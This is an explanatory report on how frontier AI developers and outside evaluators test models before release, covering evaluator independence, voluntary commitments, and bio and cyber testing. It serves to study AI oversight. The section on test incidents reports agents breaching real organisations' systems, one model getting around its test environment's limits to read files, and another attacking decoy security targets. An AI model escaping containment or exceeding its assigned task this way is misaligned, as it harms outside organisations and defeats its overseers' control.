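# Industry-led AI safety evaluations and their role in international governance

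## Who tests AI models for danger, and on whose behalf

Safety evaluations of AI models are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. The companies that train the most capable models test their own products, and they largely decide which outsiders may check the work and how much of it is made public. Since 2023, governments have relied on the same tests in their AI policies, at home and in agreements with one another. A company's results may therefore now have to convince foreign governments as well as its own managers, and whether they can depends a good deal on who ran the test and for whom.

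### The vocabulary

A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, one that can handle many kinds of task, at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can stop being a frontier model as newer models improve.

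Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some look for dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a test in which evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can break in and find it. Others look for bad tendencies, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Others attack the safeguards to learn whether a determined user could get help the model should refuse. Deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour is called red-teaming.

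An audit is broader than an evaluation, because the auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. An evaluator can learn from the model alone that it refuses to help with a weapon. To find out whether the company guards the model against theft, or whether managers overruled the safety staff, an auditor has to read internal records and interview people. Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, but they counted one early case at the lowest of their four levels of rigour. In that case METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

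Evaluations and audits are supposed to produce assurance, which is justified confidence by someone outside the developer that a safety claim is true. A good test score does not automatically provide it. The AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, wrote that the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

Capture occurs when an overseer or a rule shifts towards the interests of the companies being overseen. The usual example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which both audited and advised the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues put the fees at about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, for a client it could not easily afford to lose.

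### First, second and third parties

The standard way to sort evaluations is by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model. For example, Anthropic's staff test new Claude models and publish selected results in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a release.

In a second-party evaluation, a contractor evaluates a developer's models on the developer's behalf. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in mid-September 2026, appears to be an example. Accenture's staff will be embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. NPR describes that access as similar to an employee's.

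In a third-party evaluation, a body independent of the developer tests the model. The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models before release and answers to the British government.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, credits third-party evaluation with a far larger pool of potential testers, wider coverage of problems, freedom from conflicts of interest and a quicker response to new issues. It also treats first-, second- and third-party evaluation as points on a spectrum of independence, which is probably wise, because writers disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for an AI audit system, the second party is the other party to a contract or someone that party hires. Its example is public procurement, where an agency that buys an AI product may require a check for bias. In most writing on frontier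 models, the second party is instead a contractor working for the seller.

The term "third party" is even looser. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. *Outsider Oversight* warns that a consultant may be called a third party and still not count as external oversight, because the company under review pays for the work. NPR's report presents the Accenture arrangement as third-party evaluation, yet Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses.

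### Separate in law, dependent in practice

Even if everyone reserved "third party" for organisations with no ownership or contractual ties to the developer, the label would not guarantee independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, hold that independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working over time. An organisation can meet one of these conditions without the others. For example, it may be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on computing credits that the provider can withdraw, or it may own plenty of equipment but work under a contract that restricts what it may report.

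METR is a useful case because it discloses so much about its ties to AI companies. According to NPR, METR has autonomy over its research methods and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it can use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes. METR acknowledges that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also works out of a research centre that hosts staff from some developers, and some of the people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with company employees.

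Developers also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

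When developers let outsiders see non-public material, they typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

The concern is that evaluators can feel pressure even if nobody threatens them, though none of this shows that any particular evaluator has softened a finding. Adan and colleagues discuss "structural capture", the idea that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure tend to avoid findings that might cost them future access. An outsider would find this very hard to detect, because the evidence would mostly be tests that nobody ran.

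Cutting evaluators' ties to developers is not an obvious remedy either. Most evaluators get only the access that an ordinary user has, which Brundage and colleagues argue is often inadequate for assessing risk. The evaluators with the most access to a model are therefore likely to be those with the most to lose if a developer stops cooperating. Government testers also depend on developers' cooperation where no law compels developers to hand over unreleased models.

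### The organisations involved

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the first tests on their own models. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has published an initial statement of best practices for evaluation. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio specialise in particular risks. Commercial assessors include specialists such as Irregular, a security company that evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5, and general consultancies such as Accenture. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

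AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both examined OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The main international body concerned with testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes of ten members and has published three joint testing exercises.

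### How voluntary testing entered public policy

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the use of tools, and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised public reports that would include their safety evaluations, though they could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. Finally, they agreed to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards.

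The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) noted that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

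In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments claimed a role in the testing itself. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions as participants. Developers remained responsible for designing and conducting safety tests, while governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations took place before and after a model's deployment. Governments, rather than companies, would share results with other countries where the model was due for release, when they could do so safely. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched the UK institute at the summit. He explained in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that the public should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework".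 The statement set no deadline and did not require developers to hand over models. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In May 2024, sixteen organisations from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These went further than the 2023 promises by tying test results to decisions about safeguards and release. Each signatory was to set out this policy in a safety framework, published before the following summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and the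 company had to assess whether its models had crossed them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company was not to develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul text is much softer on outside scrutiny. Risk assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate". Companies would be open with the public unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. They would share fuller details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, as appropriate. They also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in the process. A developer could therefore write its own standard, test its own model against it and decide what to do about the results, involving outsiders only if it chose to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks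 by December 2025.

The law has since moved only partway toward independent evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. The independent checks tended to come from financial supervision and data protection rather than from rules written for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), produced by an expert group convened at the governor's request, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combined transparency requirements for developers with legal protection for outside evaluators. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The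 pledge is voluntary, and NPR reported that no law yet mandated third-party evaluation.

### Four views and four questions

People who agree that frontier models need testing still disagree about whom to trust with it. Some argue that developers should lead because they know their models best and can revise their tests as quickly as the models change. Others want independent private evaluators to do the testing, with deep access to company information and under public supervision, which is roughly the position of Brundage and colleagues. A third group argues that governments should do it because they can draw on secret knowledge of threats and have no product to sell. A fourth group would trust none of these arrangements until binding regulation is in place, arguing that voluntary evaluation lets companies take credit for oversight they still control.

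The choice between these views depends on the answers to four questions. What can a test result show about safety? What may evaluators see, and what may they publish? Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays? Can one country get assurance from another's test results without developers controlling what it learns?

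## How a developer tests a model before release

A pre-release evaluation starts with a harm that a developer wants to prevent and ends with a decision about release. The developer chooses the tasks, the version of the model to test, how hard to try to get the model to perform at its best, and what score should cause concern. Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical weapons are a convenient example because the company publishes a lot about them and relied on them when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

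### From a threat to a testable capability

Testing starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Their definitions appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards.

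A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

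The developer next has to decide which ability would make a model dangerous. OpenAI sorts the same risk into High and Critical levels. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesises that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so the company tests whether models can work out why an experiment failed. If the hypothesis is wrong, a model could do badly on these tests and still be dangerous.

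Developers have a lot of freedom at this stage. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category but prioritises biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model with unusual strengths in chemistry might therefore get less attention than it should. The wording of a threat model also matters. Anthropic formerly described CB-2 as significant help to threat actors in general. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that the newer definition is harder to meet because it treats scarce expertise as the only relevant bottleneck.

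### The kinds of test

The simplest tests are automated capability tests, in which the model answers questions and software marks the answers. One example, from SecureBio, has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, some with images. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The virologists who sat the test averaged 22.1%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI reports 56% for Astra. A developer can repeat a test like this on every version of a model, though a correct written answer does not guarantee a working experiment.

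In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to work through many steps by itself. OpenAI tests models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The test is meant to show whether a model could speed up AI research, a separate risk category in OpenAI's framework. Astra scored 78%, below the score OpenAI associates with its High level.

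Human uplift studies test whether people do better with the model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes one by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Since both groups had the internet, a gap between their scores would show what the model added. Such a trial tests the model's effect much more directly than a quiz does, but it takes time and people. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers.

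Propensity tests examine how a model tends to behave, including when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Anthropic's main propensity test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios and checks for conduct such as overstepping its instructions or taking actions that are hard to reverse. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best results so far on this audit, to which Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

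In safeguard tests, developers attack a model's protections. OpenAI used AI models to write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and tried them on Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed test set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to see whether the defences worked against unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the attacker could adjust its approach over a conversation and try repeatedly, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. This standard is hard to meet over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, a model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but all of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time.

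### Choosing a version and getting its best performance

During training, developers save successive versions of a model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. They also make "helpful-only" versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. These are useful in capability tests because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

The version tested affects what the results mean. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, the human participants generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, while the automated CB-2 tests used the final model, so the two sets of evidence came from slightly different models. Anthropic considers the earlier snapshot representative, and it may well be right. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

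Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. The Mythos 5.1 participants had web search, research tools and a mode that lets the model reason for longer. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because more elicitation can always reveal more. A single clear success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is harder to show that a model lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave up too early.

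Developers also decide how much testing is enough. Anthropic may skip uplift trials and other laborious work for models that do not push the frontier, reasoning that the results would probably not change its assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Under an earlier version of its policy, a model that was not "notably more capable" than its predecessor needed no new threshold tests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* records one such case, in which the company ran some automated tests voluntarily.

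### Turning answers into a verdict

Even a multiple-choice test leaves room for decisions about scoring. On OpenAI's 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%. It had refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The threshold for concern was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how OpenAI handled refusals. Counting them as correct is the cautious option, and OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio left refused questions out of the calculation.

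The 80% mark was also a choice. A safety framework sets a threshold in words, such as significant help to a novice, and the developer then picks a test score as a rough sign that the model may have reached it. Two developers can pick different scores for the same test. On SecureBio's virology questions, Anthropic considers a model's performance notable once it matches the average expert's score of 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Recent models easily beat both scores, so the difference did not affect their results. Developers have less information to guide them on newer tests. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the marks for three tests of advanced biological prediction, and acknowledged that this was difficult.

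A score above the mark can also be inconclusive. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be distinguished. OpenAI had a similar problem with its four biology tests for the High level. Astra exceeded the marks on three, but two of those may have been saturated. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High anyway. Each decision is defensible on its own, but the two companies drew opposite practical conclusions from tests with the same weakness.

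### Claude Opus 5.5: reached CB-1, short of CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, classes the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The argument rests mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1.

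The CB-1 classification was a precaution. Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and it had beaten the experts' average on the virology questions. It did much worse on a test of getting dangerous DNA designs past gene-synthesis companies' screening, where it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores are a good indication of whether a design would work. The company wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident that any model had passed CB-1, but it had treated less capable models as if they had, so it did the same with Mythos 5.1.

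For CB-2, the most important evidence seems to have been expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, gave some figures that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Users who lacked the expertise to challenge it tended to carry its mistakes forward.

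Another exercise, however, suggested that the model could substitute for some expertise. Frontier Design, an outside evaluator, paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans by specialists in plant disease from those by general microbiologists. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This looks quite close to the substitution for expertise that CB-2 describes, although the task was defensive and the specialists were not necessarily among the world's best. Anthropic agreed with the evaluator that the generalists had largely caught up with the specialists, but it thought the specialists still had a modest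 advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

There is no formula for combining these findings. Anthropic weighed them and concluded that the weaknesses were disqualifying, but admitted some uncertainty. It then applied the same conclusion to Opus 5.5 because the two models performed similarly, much as it had done with Opus 5 in the summer. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought it reasonable to give similar models the same classification, but complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated and that the company was relying on impressions instead. Another risk is that several modest improvements can add up to a large one, and Anthropic decides when to repeat the expensive tests that would detect it.

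### Safeguards, sign-off and the system card

A model's classification matters because it triggers safeguards. CB-1 calls for measures such as protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are automated filters that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic went further with Opus 5.5, applying the expanded biological safeguards it had used on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 even though it did not think the model had reached CB-2. This somewhat reduces the harm that could result if that judgment is wrong. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and that Anthropic plans to give verified professionals broader access.

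Developers can also change safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much legitimate work. The company continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic decides internally whether to release a model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, summarises the process for an earlier model. One team evaluated specific capabilities, a second team criticised its findings, and the case then went to the executive responsible for the scaling policy and finally to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The second team provides some challenge, but everyone in this chain works for the company. The external evaluators Frontier Design and METR both tested Opus 5.5 before release, and Anthropic says that input from external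 evaluators informs its launch decisions.

The developer then publishes the system card, a long document that includes some unflattering results. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison of AI agents, which Anthropic ran without the released product's additional safeguards. But the developer chooses what to include, and NPR found that companies can give little detail about how they reached their results. A developer can also revise a card after people have relied on it. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test and once to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully.

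### GPT-6 Astra: the first model at OpenAI's Critical cyber level

OpenAI reached the opposite kind of verdict on Astra, based on a different kind of evidence. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant levels of hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. A Critical model can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems (ones with extra protections against attack) without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

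On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on early results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were old enough that Astra might have seen them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

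OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence, but the tests that its own security experts supervised come closest to the definition of Critical. The experts gave Astra source code and standard research tools, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and could not offer ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a widely used browser. OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the test after a day. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

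The contractor Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular's results in OpenAI's card include no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts had shown success against two hardened products, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough, and it chose the higher level.

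The strongest evidence about Astra was something the model had done, while the strongest evidence about Opus 5.5 was experts' accounts of what a similar model still did badly. Those accounts are a weaker basis for a verdict because better elicitation or a different panel of experts might have produced another answer.

OpenAI released Astra despite classifying it as Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced the classification and concluded that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It launched Astra two days later, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In one of the supporting results, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the release decision depends on whether its safeguards are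 good enough, which the developer also judges.

### When a test causes harm

To find out whether a model can break into computers, evaluators have to let it try, often with its usual safeguards switched off. If they fail to contain the model, it can attack real systems outside the test.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and delayed certain larger training runs until late August. Outside organisations later investigated the incident.

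At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations. The card also reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 get around the limits of its test environment and read files elsewhere, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

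OpenAI based a new propensity test on the Hugging Face incident. It added decoy targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra. However, OpenAI later added to the Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

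Stricter isolation is the obvious precaution. OpenAI ran Astra on a newer version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout, and Irregular reported testing the model without access to the public internet. But isolation makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can go online. OpenAI gave Astra access to the web in the expert-supervised tests that came closest to the definition of Critical.

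## The case for voluntary evaluation led by developers

Supporters of voluntary evaluation think developers should lead it, bring in outsiders where they are useful, and follow shared standards instead of waiting for a regulator. Their argument starts with the practical point that few outside organisations could have run OpenAI's expert-supervised hacking tests of Astra without the company's help. Supporters need only believe that the realistic alternatives would work less well, not that AI companies are unusually trustworthy.

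### Why developers might be best placed

The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, and that few outside organisations can yet carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A developer can also test a model at any point in training, while an outsider usually has to work with the version the company provides.

Developers can also usually revise their rules for evaluation faster than legislatures can amend laws. When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By the time Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. A law that specified tests for the models of 2023 would have missed much of what evaluators now worry about. Even developers struggle to keep up. Anthropic found that laboratory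 trials of its models' biological abilities took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Still, Anthropic's (2026) version history lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, four of which took effect within about three months. But a company can also quickly drop a rule it finds inconvenient.

Some results are also dangerous to publish. The Forum warns that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people get around them, and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a vetted auditor or a government, which can keep them confidential.

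Finally, companies can adopt a common practice in many countries without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such documents. Lawmakers thus borrowed from a voluntary practice. But the practice spread unevenly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the promised framework.

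### What the Forum wants from outsiders

The Forum's report on third-party assessment describes its members' practices and divides the work by purpose, into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. If a company reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for automating AI research, an assessor might rerun the tests, which can expose coding errors or show that the score depends on small changes in the prompts. An assessor might also examine whether a test is well designed, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor checks the reasoning from the results to the release decision for mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

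In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods. The evaluator METR has its own tasks for measuring autonomous research ability, and another, Apollo Research, specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Outsiders may also attack the safeguards. A conclusion that several parties reach by different methods is less likely to be an accident of how one of them tested.

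Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. The Forum acknowledges that its purpose is more to design specialised tests or add capacity than to evaluate safety claims. A virologist hired to help write a test, for example, adds expertise but does not check the developer's conclusions.

The developer decides which of these it needs, and when. According to the Forum, developers engage assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to produce useful results, and targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from the critical thresholds. This seems a sensible use of scarce assessors, but the developer's own tests largely determine how far away the model appears to be. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will probably underestimate its need for outside help too. The Forum also allows a company's own staff to do open-ended robustness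 assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. Such a review might well catch errors, but it would still be a first-party evaluation.

### Private standards as a second-best option

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a more general argument for private governance. They compare private standards with government regulation as each works in practice, and warn against rejecting standards because they fall short of an ideal that no institution could meet, a mistake economists call the nirvana fallacy.

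Supporters of voluntary standards think they have four advantages. Several bodies can try different approaches at once and keep what works. The people writing the standards are close to the technology, and they can revise the standards quickly. Companies can also apply the same standard across borders. Supporters cite the internet, mobile networks and encryption as precedents, which developed largely through voluntary technical standards.

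Mueller and Yoo concede that standards do not bind anyone, that companies may race to the bottom, and that industry can capture the process. They also discuss competition between countries and barriers to participation. They think carefully designed standards bodies and government support can keep these problems manageable.

However, the standards they defend come from open processes that include people outside industry, whereas each developer writes its own safety framework. Their argument therefore supports building a proper standards system more than it supports current practice. The precedents may also make compliance look easier than it would be. A phone that doesn't follow a wireless standard cannot connect, but a model released without a biology test works just as well and reaches the market sooner.

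### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent attempt at self-regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and Trump ordered the executive branch to adopt the term the same day.

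The companies agreed to four steps:

1. Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls.
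4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal and external teams and make sure the company acts on them.

The third step is worded fairly narrowly. It calls for the auditor to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could confirm that a filter works as the company designed it without asking whether the design was good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices themselves.

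The Accord has no legal force, and none of its four steps includes a penalty for a company that fails to carry it out. But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Still, the arrangement moved faster than a statute probably would have. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same date. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check.

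### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The Accord is too new to have much of a record, but the 2023 White House commitments have one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team discussed the rest.

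The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Supporters of industry-led evaluation could take some encouragement from this, but all six members were also among the first companies to sign, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the Forum.

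The results were worse on several points that matter for outside scrutiny. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the promised risks, and only they got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34%. For protecting model weights, the numerical values that a thief would need to copy a model, it was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower one.)

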